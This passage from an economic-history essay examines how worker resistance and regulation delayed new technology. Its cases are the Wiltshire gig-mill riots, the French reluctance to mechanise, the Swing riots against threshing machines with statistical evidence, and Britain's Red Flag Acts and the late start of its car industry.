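| Spinning jenny | In use before 1776 | Riot in 1776; took hold in the late 1780s |
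| Scribbling machine | From the late 1770s | First recorded in 1791, when a crowd burned it |
| Fly-shuttle | From soon after 1760 | Rare in Wiltshire in 1803; probably general by 1815 |
| Gig mill | 5 in 1806, 72 in 1817 | Gloucestershire: on fine cloth in the 1790s. Wiltshire: a few by 1802 |
| Shearing frame | Large mills mostly from 1809 | Bath area: by 1802. Trowbridge: mostly after 1816 |

The West was clearly late with the first three machines, but riots were not always the reason. Early jennies were poorly suited to the fine yarn that western clothiers (cloth manufacturers) needed, and they caught on when trade expanded in the late 1780s. They met little violence then, probably because the people they replaced were mostly women scattered across the countryside. The objections came from landlords and parish officers, who saw the cost of poor relief rising. In 1793 they offered clothiers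 a subsidy to keep sending out wool for hand spinning.

The fly-shuttle is stronger evidence that resistance caused delay. In 1792 dragoons put down a disturbance over its introduction at Trowbridge, yet the weavers seem to have won, since most Wiltshire weavers in 1803 had never seen one. Clothiers still needed weavers willing to use the device after the soldiers left. One clothier from Bradford-on-Avon had already opened a factory at Malmesbury, well away from the cloth towns, to use machinery in peace. Weavers on narrow looms may have resisted less, because the fly-shuttle saved them time without replacing anyone.

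The finishing machines reverse the pattern. When Bamford's mill came up for sale in 1802, it had two gig mills and eighteen shearing frames. In 1797 Benjamin Gott of Leeds, the largest wool manufacturer of the time, was using neither machine because his skilled workers prevented it. The finishing machines are presumably Randall's one major exception. Yorkshire's slowness may also have had a technical cause, since a Leeds manufacturer quoted in *The Industrial Revolution* maintained that Yorkshire cloth made before 1813 could not stand finishing on a gig mill. Either way, Yorkshire did not overtake the West by adopting the gig mill sooner.

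### The Wiltshire riots of 1799 to 1802

In the 1790s Gloucestershire clothiers began using gig mills on fine cloth, and their workers let them. Wiltshire lost trade as a result. Shearmen there threatened mill owners from 1799. When some Wiltshire clothiers installed gig mills in the slump that followed, a campaign of violence broke out.

The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, listed the attacks of April to July 1802 in an offer of pardon to informers. Attackers burned hayricks and barns, fired guns into the houses of manufacturers and their workmen, and stopped a cart on the downs to slash the cloth inside. They burned down Clifford Mill in Somerset and shot at a sentry guarding a factory at Staverton.

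On 22 July armed men with blackened faces burned Littleton Mill, which belonged to the Trowbridge clothier Francis Naish. Naish lost about £8,000. The Trowbridge clothiers then granted all their shearmen's demands. But a fortnight later, after the arrest of one of Naish's workmen, rioters burned Naish's house and workshops too.

The government did help the clothiers. It sent James Read, a London magistrate, to collect evidence against the shearmen's union, and Tolpuddle Martyrs, a labour history site, records that five men accused of administering an illegal oath spent seven months in jail. In March 1803 the authorities hanged Thomas Helliker, an apprentice, for taking part in the Littleton attack. Trowbridge Museum's *Research Spotlight* casts doubt on the case against him. The main witness had changed his story and seems to have received £500, another man who was in the room never testified,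 and Helliker's alibi witness disappeared to Leeds.

Clothiers had less help locally. According to British History Online, much of Wiltshire agreed with the workers, magistrates were not eager to intervene, and some small manufacturers did not want machines that would favour their richer rivals.

Horn's claim that the gig mill did not return to the district until after 1815 is probably too sweeping. The Trowbridge firm of J. & T. Clark had one in 1804, though it gave up finishing its own cloth in 1808, possibly because of new violence. Country mills probably had less trouble than mills in the towns. A delay of roughly a dozen years seems a fair estimate for the Wiltshire towns.

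Some of the machinery moved. Before the end of 1802 Naish had bought Bamford's old mill at Twerton, far enough from Trowbridge to work undisturbed. Other Wiltshire clothiers sent their cloth elsewhere for finishing. Bath and Gloucestershire gained part of what Wiltshire's towns lost.

The riots probably did not hand the trade to Yorkshire. Yorkshire's rise began early in the eighteenth century, before any of these disputes over machines, and Randall accepts that its products and marketing were important. Wiltshire also prospered while its workers were keeping machines out. The Clarks' capital grew from £1,634 in 1804 to £10,929 in 1815, and the lasting decline set in after 1815, just as the machines were spreading. British History Online attributes the decline to the limited market for fine cloth, competition from worsteds and, in the early stages, more expensive coal, rather than to late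 mechanisation. Foreign tariffs also hurt exports. Resistance may have weakened the West, but the region would have faced these problems even if its shearmen had accepted the gig mill.

### How much of the French lag was fear?

Charles Ballot, a historian of French mechanisation, concluded that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle to machines in France, and Frank Manuel, who studied French machine-breaking, agreed. The authorities severely punished the attacks of 1790 and 1791, and a decree of September 1791 compensated the victims. After that there was almost no machine-breaking until 1815. Workers broke two shearing machines between 1816 and 1821 but did not stop the machine's spread.

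Horn offers another explanation for the quiet years, that employers had stopped buying machines and so left rioters little to attack. A lack of riots fits both accounts, so choosing between them depends on what employers and officials wrote at the time. Some of this evidence supports Horn. In 1796, for example, administrators of the Somme, in northern France, complained that public prejudice against machines had led businessmen to abandon cotton.

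By 1796, however, France had been at war for four years. War cut off trade and raw materials, and a Wiltshire clothier said in 1803 that since the Revolution "we have had the market of the world in our hands". Wiltshire was slow to adopt machines, so better technology can hardly have been the only reason English cloth sold so well. French wages were also generally lower than English ones, which made labour-saving machines less valuable in France. And France was already behind before 1789, when it was still importing English machines and mechanics to run them.

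Horn's thesis fits the years after 1799 least well. Employers now believed that the government had the workers under control, and they began to mechanise again. By Horn's account, they were held back by poor transport, scarce raw materials, a shortage of skilled labour, smuggling and the war. Protection alone was therefore not enough to close the gap. Horn's later book takes a more favourable view of the outcome. According to a review of it, *The Path Not Taken* (2012), the book argues that machine-breaking led the French state to intervene more in industry, and that the Revolution was good for the economy in the end.

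The best evidence that fear delayed French mechanisation comes from the period between July 1789 and the outbreak of war in April 1792. The ban at Troyes, the advice at Yvetot, the Norman commission's report and the manufacturers' petition all date from those years. Together they make a good case that fear delayed the start of mechanisation by two or three years in parts of Normandy and Champagne. The delay during the rest of the decade could be due to fear, the war or both.

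## When local authorities side with the rioters: the threshing machine after 1830

In the English countryside the government relied on magistrates, mostly local landowners and clergymen, to keep order. In the autumn of 1830 farm labourers across southern England began breaking threshing machines, and some magistrates responded by asking farmers to give up the machines. Ministers rebuked these magistrates and sent judges to punish the rioters. Even so, farmers in much of the south seem to have gone without the machines for years.

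### Threshing by hand and by machine

Threshing loosens grain from its husk. Labourers spread sheaves on a barn floor and beat them with a flail, a long stick with a shorter one hinged to its end. The work was exhausting, but it lasted through the months when there was little else to do in the fields. According to *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020), threshing provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. The paper quotes a Canterbury landowner whose parish had no machines, and whose barns could employ at least fifteen men threshing until May.

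The Scottish millwright Andrew Meikle invented the first successful threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and broke down often, so they spread slowly until about 1810, when they became cheaper and more reliable. According to a policy brief quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019), the machine did in weeks the work that had kept labourers busy for months.

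Caprettini and Voth's 2019 manuscript of *Rage Against the Machines* gives more exact figures, drawn from descriptions of 121 machines in county farm surveys of the time. A horse-driven machine threshed about five times as much wheat per worker as the flail, and a water-driven one more than ten times as much. These averages come from only 24 horse-driven machines and three water-driven ones. Machines turned by hand saved nothing, and a surveyor called one in Berkshire "more curious than useful".

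The men who lost the work did not get jobs running the machines, because horses, women and boys could do most of that work. In the parishes that answered a government inquiry published in 1834, unemployment among farm labourers averaged about 13% in winter and 7% in summer. The gap between winter and summer unemployment was about two percentage points wider for each threshing machine on record.

### The riots

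The first attacks came in August 1830 around Elham, in east Kent. By the end of November the rioting had reached Sussex, Hampshire, Berkshire, Wiltshire and Norfolk. Labourers went from farm to farm in daylight, demanding higher wages and breaking machines, while other people burned barns and haystacks at night. Farmers received threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", the invented leader the riots are named after.

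Caprettini and Voth count more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties up to the end of 1832, about four-fifths of them before May 1831. Crowds attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Only about one incident in six was an attack on a threshing machine, and the rest included arson, threats and clashes with the authorities.

The labourers had many other grievances. The spring and summer of 1830 had been unusually wet, and the harvest was poor. Enclosure, the conversion of common land into private fields, had taken away the land where many families grazed a cow or a few sheep. Poor relief was under strain. News had also arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium. Voth, interviewed for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), compared the outbreak to a wildfire.

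### Magistrates against the Home Office

In October, the first machine-breakers to come before the East Kent magistrates got only a few days in jail. The chairman, Sir Edward Knatchbull, hoped that leniency would calm the county, but the attacks continued.

On 24 November the magistrates around North Walsham in Norfolk published a notice blaming the disturbances on threshing machines and low wages. It recommended that farmers stop using the machines and pay ten shillings a week. A labourer who read it could reasonably conclude that those enforcing the law agreed with the rioters about the machines.

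Many farmers were also less attached to their machines than the Yorkshire mill owners had been. Some took them apart before a crowd arrived, or left them out to be broken. Others told the labourers they would gladly pay more if landlords lowered rents and clergymen lowered tithes, the share of farm produce owed to the Church. A threshing machine ran for a few weeks a year, so a farmer under pressure from both sides lost little by giving it up to keep the peace.

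Lord Melbourne, who became Home Secretary in late November, opposed these concessions. The government offered rewards of £500 for the conviction of rioters and arsonists. On 8 December Melbourne sent magistrates a circular telling them to stop fixing wages under threat and to stop recommending that farmers give up machines, which were entitled to the same legal protection as any other property.

Ministers also took many of the trials out of local control by appointing special commissions, temporary courts under judges sent from London, for Hampshire, Berkshire, Wiltshire, Dorset and Buckinghamshire. The rioters had killed nobody, but judges across all the courts that tried them passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of these. It hanged nineteen people, transported about 480 to Australia and imprisoned nearly 650.

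As in the Luddite trials, most of the heaviest sentences were for crimes other than breaking the disputed machine. Under an Act of 1827, anyone who destroyed a threshing machine faced at most seven years' transportation. Arson and robbery carried the death penalty, and most of those hanged were arsonists. A crowd that demanded money from a farmer after breaking the machine had legally committed robbery.

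This was suppression on a large scale, but a farmer deciding whether to buy a machine the following year had to think about neighbours as well as judges. William Cartwright had been able to defend a Yorkshire mill with stone barricades and soldiers, but a farmer's wealth stood in the open as stacks of straw and unthreshed grain. One person could burn them at night without being seen, and there were too many for any army to guard.

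### Did the machines cause the riots?

Historians had long listed threshing machines among the causes of the Swing riots, along with poverty, enclosure and the poor laws, but nobody could say how much each mattered. To find out, Caprettini and Voth had to locate the machines themselves, because no official had counted them. They searched 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, usually because a farm with one was for sale or to let. They added the machines listed in the farm surveys and matched the data to 9,674 parishes in England and Wales.

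At least one riot occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded threshing machine, compared with 13.6% of parishes with none recorded. The records miss most machines, however. Crowds attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. Many parishes with no recorded machine must therefore have had one, which probably makes the difference in riot rates look smaller than it was.

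A simple comparison like this could mislead in other ways too. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Or something else, such as a large number of poor labourers, may have led to both machines and riots. The comparison needs parishes that had more machines for reasons unrelated to how angry the labourers were.

Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether threshing machines caused riots. Early machines were worth using only on wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. In Britain, heavy clay soils were often waterlogged and hard to work, so farmers there grew less wheat and had less use for a machine. Labourers' discontent had no effect on a parish's soil type. If parishes on lighter soil had more machines and more riots, and differed in no other relevant way, the machines probably caused the additional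 riots. When soil type is used this way, economists call it an instrument.

Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with none, and about half as many riots, roughly 0.2 per parish compared with 0.4. Heavy soil was not linked to population density, the share of people in farming, spending on poor relief or the amount of land under cereals. It was also not linked to arson and machine-breaking before 1830, which is probably the most reassuring check, because if light-soil parishes had always been more unruly, the difference would have appeared earlier.

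The table gives the estimated number of extra riots in 1830 to 1832 for each recorded machine. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in the 2019 manuscript. All the estimates allow for differences between regions or counties.

| Comparison | Extra riots per recorded machine | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All parishes, without the soil method | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.49 |
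| Soil method | 6.6 | 3.1 to 10.0 |
| Soil method, allowing for similarity between parishes up to 100 km apart | 6.6 | 0.2 to 12.9 |
| Soil method, within counties | 4.4 | 1.1 to 7.8 |
| Far from industrial towns | 0.46 | 0.25 to 0.66 |
| Near industrial towns | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Much land enclosed | 0.56 | 0.33 to 0.78 |
| Little land enclosed | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |

The estimate of 6.6 riots is too high to be the effect of a single machine. The records contain about 600 machines, which would imply nearly 4,000 riots, more than took place. Most likely, each recorded machine stands for several that nobody advertised. If the records include only 11% of machines, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, the effect of each machine would be roughly 0.7 riots, which is believable.

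The soil method also assumes that soil affected riots only through machines. Wheat farms may have differed from oat farms in other ways that mattered to labourers, such as how much work they offered in winter or how many men they laid off after harvest. Caprettini and Voth found that such differences would have to account for about three-quarters of the link between soil and riots before their result stopped being statistically significant. It seems safe to say that machines helped cause the riots, but how much they contributed is much less certain, particularly once the calculation allows for similarities between nearby parishes.

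### Nearby jobs and lost commons

The link between threshing machines and riots was weaker where labourers could find other work. In the half of parishes closest to fifteen manufacturing centres, each recorded machine was associated with 0.18 more riots, compared with 0.46 in the more distant half. A labourer who lost his winter threshing work near a growing town could look for a job there, while one in a remote village could do little but ask the parish for relief.

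In an article for LSE, Caprettini and Voth go further and write that areas near the industrial towns saw little violent unrest. Their averages do not support this, since parishes nearer the towns and those farther away both had about 0.31 riots on average. The fifteen centres include London and Norwich, which were not far from some of the worst rioting. Other jobs may have weakened labourers' reaction to the machines, but they did not prevent unrest in the nearer parishes.

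Enclosure worked in the opposite direction. Where more of the common land had been enclosed, each recorded machine was associated with 0.56 extra riots, compared with 0.16 where less had been. Families who lost their grazing rights could no longer get through a bad winter on milk and the sale of an animal, so they depended on wages. Caprettini and Voth regard both comparisons as only suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

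### Did the riots slow the machine?

Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return to much of southern England on the old scale for a generation after the 1830 riots. They considered the farm labourers the most successful machine-breakers of the century, which is surprising because the labourers had no union and lost nearly every confrontation with the army.

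Caprettini and Voth's data at first seemed to support this. The abstract of their 2017 working paper *Rage Against the Machines* reported that in areas affected by the riots, technology adoption and the rate of patenting "slowed down for decades thereafter".

Neither result appears in the two economists' 2020 article, their December 2019 manuscript or its long appendix. The published abstract no longer mentions any slowdown. The journal prints short papers, so the economists may have cut the results to concentrate on the causes of the riots, or they may have come to doubt the results. Either way, the claim of a slowdown lasting decades should not carry much weight.

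Slower adoption in the riot areas would also be hard to interpret. Parishes where crowds attacked machines already had some, so fewer farmers there may have been left to buy one. If farners in those parishes sold their machines to people in quieter ones, the gap would partly reflect machines moving between parishes.

Comparing riotous parishes with quiet ones could also understate the effect of the riots. A farmer in a quiet parish would probably have heard about barns burning nearby, and may have decided not to buy a machine either. If the riots frightened farmers across Wiltshire, comparing parishes within the county would miss most of the delay they caused.

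In figures from an 1834 report, unemployment still rose more in winter in parishes where threshing machines had been recorded before the riots. Some of those machines may have been running again by then, which would mean the rioters had not driven them out completely. But this is at best a hint, because light-soil wheat parishes may have had more idle men every winter, with or without machines.

### Cheap labour

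The main rival explanation for the machine's absence is that labour in the south was too cheap to be worth replacing. The threshing machine caught on earliest in Scotland and the north-east of England, where farm wages were higher and mines and factories competed for workers. In Banffshire there was "no doubt of their soon coming into general use", according to a 1794 survey quoted in the 2019 manuscript. Southern farmers had hardly begun to buy the machines at that time. The Captain Swing riots cannot explain this difference, which appeared more than thirty years before them.

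Poor relief made the machine even less attractive in the south. Farmers paid most of the local tax that supported the unemployed, so a parish that replaced its threshers with machines still had to feed the men. For example, if a machine saved its owner £20 in wages over the winter, but relief for the men it displaced cost the parish £12, the parish as a whole would gain only £8. An owner who paid a quarter of the tax would gain £17, and the neighbours would pay the other £9 of relief.

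This helps explain why so many farmers and magistrates were willing to see the machines go. Each farmer had reason to own one but also to wish that the neighbours did not. A notice from the magistrates or a visit from a crowd made everyone stop at the same time. The Nottingham hosiers had failed to maintain a similar agreement because any firm that broke it could undersell the rest. A farmer who went back to machine threshing saved less and risked losing a year's harvest to fire.

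The traveller James Caird came across an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers "thrown upon him" that he set them to dig the land with spades instead of ploughing it. Caprettini and Voth cite this as a sign that farmers avoided labour-saving methods where they feared protest. But it fits the cheap-labour explanation at least as well, because if the farmer had to support the men anyway, it made sense to give them work.

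Cheap labour does not easily explain the timing, however. Labour had been plentiful in the south since soldiers returned from the Napoleonic Wars in 1815, yet farmers kept buying threshing machines for the next fifteen years. Wages did not collapse in 1830, and in many places they rose after the riots, which should have made the machines more attractive. Farmers almost certainly gave up the machines so suddenly in the winter of 1830 because of the crowds, the fires and the magistrates who advised them to give way.

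The machines' long absence afterwards is harder to explain. Because wages were low, a southern farmer lost little by returning to the flail, so even a small risk of arson could deter him from buying a machine. The same threat would probably have deterred fewer farmers in Northumberland, where hand threshing cost more. If so, low wages made the threat more effective, and the rioters were not solely responsible for the delay.

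The threshing machines that finally took over were also better than the earlier ones. From the 1840s, and especially after 1850, contractors took improved machines and portable steam engines from farm to farm, so farmers could hire the equipment for a few days instead of buying it. By the later nineteenth century, machine threshing was normal in the south as well. The riots slowed the machine's spread there but did not reduce how widely it was eventually used. They could have delayed it by anything from a few years to most of a generation, and Caprettini and Voth's published count of machines cannot narrow that range because it stops in July 1830.

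## Restricting how a machine may be used: the red flag acts

Contractors needed the public roads to move steam engines from farm to farm, and from 1861 Parliament regulated how engines could use them. The Locomotive Acts, the best known of which is the "Red Flag Act" of 1865, kept the engines legal but set rules for their size, speed and crew. The heavy engines that Parliament had in mind spread anyway. The same rules made light passenger vehicles almost useless, but they can have delayed British car making by only a few years, because the car was still very new when Parliament changed the law in 1896. Many writers blame the Acts for Britain's late start in making motor cars.

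### Steam carriages and turnpike tolls

Walter Hancock ran steam coaches for paying passengers in London in the 1830s. They travelled at 15 to 20 miles an hour, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*. An 1836 newspaper count, cited in John Agnew's 2020 article on the road-engine laws of the 1860s, found that one of Hancock's carriages made 158 trips from the City to Paddington and Islington in about a month and carried 2,980 passengers, or about 19 a trip. In 1833 a court convicted the driver of a horse omnibus of "wantonly damaging" a Hancock carriage by driving into it.

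Outside London, steam carriages depended on the turnpike trusts, local bodies that maintained main roads and charged tolls. Trusts usually charged by the horse, a method that didn't work for steam carriages, and some set very high rates for steam. A Commons committee learned in 1831 that a steam carriage between Liverpool and Prescot would pay £2 8s, twelve times the toll on a loaded stagecoach. A steam service also ran on the road from Gloucester to Cheltenham that year. Agnew suggests that the trust in charge of that road may have been motivated by fear of damage to the surface, or of losing the tolls from horse traffic that paid for repairs.

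Tolls like these could close a road to steam carriages, but they were not the only reason the carriages failed. The carriages had to stop often for water, preferably clean, and their boilers were dangerous. One exploded because a workman had wired down the relief valve against orders. Railways soon offered faster and smoother travel between cities. Even Hancock's service, which ran on London streets, did not last.

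### The Act of 1861

By the late 1850s most steam vehicles on British roads were traction engines, heavy machines that pulled wagons or powered ploughs and threshing machines. They caused more nuisance than the old steam coaches, whose builders had burned coke to avoid smoke and had muffled the exhaust. Traction engines burned coal, had tall chimneys and could fill a narrow lane.

Makers of road engines wanted a clear right to use the roads at a fair toll. In 1859 the minister Sir George Lewis opposed a bill to give them one, arguing, according to Hansard, that people had so far tried road engines "upon only a very narrow scale". Two years later Parliament passed the Locomotive Act 1861. Its preamble said that road engines would become common and that some local tolls might be "prohibitory".

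The table shows how the main limits changed over the next 35 years. Local authorities could permit engines above the weight and width limits of the first three Acts.

| | 1861 | 1865 | 1878 (England) | 1896 (light vehicles only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | up to 12 tons | up to 14 tons | up to 14 tons | under 3 tons unladen |
| Width | 7 feet | 9 feet | 9 feet | left to regulations |
| Speed in the country | 10 mph | 4 mph | 4 mph | 14 mph |
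| Speed in towns | 5 mph | 2 mph | 2 mph | 14 mph |
| Minimum crew | 2 | 3 | 3 | none set |
| Person walking ahead | none | at least 60 yards, with a red flag | at least 20 yards, no flag | none |

The toll scale was the most valuable part of the *Locomotive Act 1861* for engine owners. Under the Act's first section, they paid one horse's toll for every two tons of an engine's weight, and at most two horses' toll for each pair of wheels on a wagon behind it. The owner of a 12-ton engine with one four-wheeled wagon therefore paid no more than the toll for ten horses. Owners also had to fit wide, smooth wheels, which spread the weight and did less damage to the road.

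Section 5 of the *Locomotive Act 1861* allowed the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary, to ban or restrict any kind of engine he thought dangerous or inconvenient to the public. The ban or restriction could apply to one road or to every road in the country. Anyone who disobeyed faced a fine of up to £10.

### Banning orders

Local opponents of the engines began using this power in 1862. They sent a complaint to the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, usually with the support of the local magistrates. Grey asked the county's chief constable to check the facts, and felt bound to issue an order if the chief constable agreed. A minority of local people could obtain an order, as Agnew says happened at Eastry, in Kent. Agnew also describes an order in the north that led the *Leeds Mercury* to doubt whether the chief constable who supported it had ever seen an engine.

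According to Hansard, Grey told the Commons in April 1865 that he had never banned engines outright anywhere, but had only restricted them to certain hours, generally from ten or eleven at night until six or seven in the morning. That was little help to a farmer who needed an engine by day, because under an order a ploughing engine could not legally travel by road from one field to the next in daylight. Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, said he would have to give up the engines if such a rule applied to him, partly because it was so difficult to get one into a field in the dark.

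According to Hansard, the Earl of Hardwicke went further and told the Lords that the orders had almost entirely stopped the use of road engines. He was asking for a new law at the time and was probably exaggerating. The orders applied district by district, and Agnew found none in Scotland.

### The bargain of 1865

Engine makers and farmers campaigned against the orders, and in March 1865 three MPs introduced a bill to regulate road engines "for agricultural and other purposes", in Hansard's wording. The bill would remove the Home Secretary's power to ban engines and allow larger ones on the road. In exchange, engines would have to travel at walking pace with a third crew member on foot in front. The slow pace mattered little to the owners, who would gain the right to move their engines in daylight.

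MPs spent much of the April debate on how far ahead of the engine this person should walk. One wanted 100 yards. Sir John Shelley replied that the man might as well be in the next parish, and the Commons voted by 90 to 32 to make 60 yards the maximum. In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon pointed out that a man could obey this rule by walking five yards in front, too close to warn anyone in time. The Lords sent the bill to a select committee, and the Act passed in July made 60 yards the minimum. The same committee probably added the red flag, since Carnarvon had spoken of the man signalling with his hand.

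Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints the main rules. The person in front of the engine had to keep the flag "constantly displayed", warn riders, help horses past and signal the driver when to stop. Anyone with a horse could also stop the engine by raising a hand. The driver was never allowed to sound the whistle.

Several towns used local powers to reinstate the banning orders on their streets. Agnew lists orders made within months in Bury St Edmunds, Cambridge, Dover, London and Stoke-upon-Trent. One let engines move only between three and eight in the morning, and the other four allowed them through at night, until six, seven or nine.

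### Horses, narrow lanes and the cost of repairs

Supporters of restriction in 1865 had practical complaints. Grey said there had been fatal accidents. Some lanes were only twelve or fourteen feet wide, so a nine-foot engine would block them, and it was not clear who would have to back up. Many country bridges were weak. Mr Greenwood, who later tried to defeat the bill at its third reading, argued that small ratepayers would pay for the damage heavy engines did to the roads.

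The evidence about horses was mixed. A member who lived near Rochester said engines had used its narrow streets for seven years without an accident. The Earl of Caithness had driven one 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats and claimed not to have frightened any horses. He thought carters caused much of the trouble by seizing their horses' heads when they saw an engine coming. A Commons committee heard more evidence in 1873, and according to Hansard, even witnesses who opposed the engines admitted that horses soon got used to them. This suggests that the precautions of 1865 were more useful when the engines were new.

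The 1865 Act cannot have been meant to stop the motor car, because Carl Benz did not patent his petrol car until 1886. Kyprianou nevertheless repeats the popular story that railway and stagecoach owners got the Act passed for that purpose, in a blog post for the Open University's law school that compares the Act with present-day rules for driverless vehicles.

Railway and coach owners may still have wanted to restrict steam on the roads, though historians disagree about how much. Turnpike trusts had an obvious financial interest in the tolls, but the railways' interest is less obvious because traction engines also brought them business. Hansard's report of an 1860 debate mentions engines in the north that carried coal from railway stations into towns. Private lobbying may have left no trace in the debates, but the complaints about horses, lanes and repairs are enough to explain the Act, and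 the engines' own supporters introduced the bill.

The Act covered cars because Parliament had applied its rules to every vehicle "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power". Thirty years later, that included a two-seater with a petrol engine.

### What changed in 1878

The red flag was compulsory in England for only thirteen years. The *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* replaced the paragraph that required it with one that did not mention a flag. Under the new paragraph, a member of the crew had to walk at least twenty yards ahead of the engine and help horses past if necessary. Some counties still demanded a flag in their by-laws, although they had no power to do so, and West Sussex called for a second one behind the engine.

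Many accounts, including those of Mental Floss and Solicitors Journal, nevertheless say the flag was required until 1896. Henry Chaplin, the minister who took the 1896 bill through the Commons, made the same mistake when he told MPs that existing law required a man to walk twenty yards ahead "waving a red flag in his hand", according to Hansard. He had combined the distance from the 1878 law with the flag from the 1865 law.

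The 1878 Act also limited local bans. A council could close its roads to engines for no more than eight consecutive hours in a day, whereas the Home Office's night-only orders had closed them for about sixteen. Counties could charge up to £10 a year for a licence, but not for an engine used only on farms. The Act left the 1865 speed limits unchanged.

### Traction engines under the Acts

According to Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, road steamers of all kinds multiplied faster after 1861 because they now had legal recognition and paid the same tolls as horse traffic. A company formed that August to sell one type of engine tried to raise £30,000 with a prospectus that advertised the new tolls. Regulation helped the technology, at least until the banning orders began.

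The use of engines seems to have kept growing under the stricter Act of 1865. An MP told the Commons in 1877 that every manufacturer agreed it had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before. This claim is more believable because the manufacturers wanted looser rules, and saying that business was booming did not obviously help their case. But engines were improving and farming was mechanising, so use might have grown even faster without the flag.

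Heavy haulage remained practical under the rules because each engine pulled such a large load. Caithness said that one engine could pull forty tons, as much as thirty or forty horses, at a tenth of the cost. He was an enthusiast, and the true saving was probably smaller. The 1865 Act required a crew of four for an engine with more than two wagons, but that still meant ten tons per person. Engines limited to four miles an hour were also not much slower than horses pulling a heavy load.

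The same rules made small passenger vehicles impractical. Two people who wanted to drive twenty miles needed a third to walk in front, and the journey took at least five hours. It would have taken under an hour and a half at the 14 miles an hour that Parliament allowed in 1896. A horse and trap was faster than a car driven within the law and needed no attendant. Hardly anyone had reason to buy such a vehicle for transport, so adoption could not rise far above zero while the Acts applied.

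### The campaign for the car, 1895 and 1896

Some of the few motorists in Britain in 1895 disobeyed the law. In July Evelyn Ellis drove a French-built Panhard from Southampton to Datchet, and then on to Malvern. Ellis hoped the police would prosecute him and so draw attention to the law, but they did not.

Other drivers did go to court. In October the police stopped a small petrol car that John Henry Knight had built at Farnham, and magistrates fined both Knight and the assistant who was driving it. Walter Arnold's case followed in January 1896. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014), which calls him William, reports that a constable at Paddock Wood in Kent saw Arnold's imported Benz from his cottage window, going at about eight miles an hour, and caught up with it half an hour later.

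The constable objected that the car had only two people on it, with nobody walking in front, and that it did not display the owner's name. He did not mention a flag. Arnold's licence for a four-wheeled carriage did not help him, because the law treated the Benz as a locomotive. The court fined him 8s in total, 5s on one charge and 1s on each of three others, and costs brought the bill to £4 6s. The court was enforcing a whole set of traction-engine rules, of which speed was only one, although people often describe the case as Britain's first speeding conviction.

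Sir David Salomons, the mayor of Tunbridge Wells and a keen amateur engineer, was one of two men who did much of the lobbying. He held a motor exhibition in the town in October 1895. The showground was too soft to drive on, so he led the vehicles onto the public road, where the horses reportedly took no notice. He also headed the Self-Propelled Traffic Association and spent many hours advising officials on what a new law should contain.

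Harry Lawson, a company promoter, had a good deal of money at stake. In 1895 his British Motor Syndicate bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents, which would be worth little as long as cars had to travel at walking pace. The syndicate campaigned for repeal and tried to win over fashionable society. In February 1896, just before a large motor show that Lawson had organised, Ellis took the Prince of Wales for a drive in London. The prince asked Ellis to slow down but was impressed.

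The campaign met little organised resistance. The previous Liberal government had already drafted a bill, and the Conservatives took it over. Lord Harris introduced it in the Lords and said, in Hansard's summary, that existing law prevented "the use, and consequently the manufacture" of light vehicles. Chaplin told the Commons that England was far behind and that foreigners held the main patents.

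Most of the objections in the Commons concerned the cost of road repairs. The Lords had doubled the bill's original weight limit from two tons to four, which alarmed the county councils, and the final Act set it at three. Dr Tanner, an Irish member, defended London's cabmen and predicted that a £250 car would break down within a fortnight. A. J. Mundella, a former minister, wanted the details left to regulations that officials could change as the invention developed. He thought that restrictive laws had already put Britain behind in electricity and the telephone.

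The UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules if they gave off no smoke or visible vapour and pulled no more than one other vehicle. The exempted vehicles needed a lamp at night and a bell or other warning instrument. The Act set a speed limit of 14 miles an hour but let the Local Government Board, Chaplin's department, choose a lower one, and it chose 12. Traction engines remained under the older Acts. In 1916 Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still advised their owners on the 1865 lighting rules.

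On 14 November 1896, the day the Act took effect, Lawson led about thirty vehicles from London to Brighton. Before they set off, the motorists tore up a red flag, although English law had stopped requiring one eighteen years earlier.

### How far the Acts delayed the car

The French and German industries were still tiny when Britain changed its law. Benz sold its first cars in the late 1880s, and Peugeot and Panhard began regular sales in France around 1891. In 1895 Benz built about 135 cars and Peugeot about 70. A British firm founded in 1891 under a less restrictive law might have gained five years of experience, but only in making a few dozen cars a year.

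Britain had more than caught up as a car market by 1914. The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour and made owners register their cars, so there are good figures from then on. Britain had about 8,500 private cars in 1904 and 132,000 in 1914. On the usual estimates, France had a little over 100,000 by 1914 and Germany about 60,000. The Locomotive Acts therefore delayed the car's start in Britain but did not reduce the number of people who eventually bought one.

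British manufacturers recovered more slowly. In 1913 they built about 34,000 vehicles, compared with about 45,000 in France and perhaps 20,000 in Germany. The late start could explain the remaining gap with France. French firms had several more years to train mechanics, find suppliers and build a reputation, and British motorists bought many French cars in the years after 1896.

Germany is the main difficulty for this argument. German engineers invented the petrol car and had no red flag act, yet by 1913 Germany was behind Britain in both production and use. The United States is also a difficulty. The Duryea company, the first there to build a batch of cars to one design, made only thirteen in 1896, although Chaplin told MPs that year that Americans already used such vehicles widely. American firms started about as late as British ones, though they faced hardly any legal obstacle, and by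 1913 they were building more than ten times as many vehicles.

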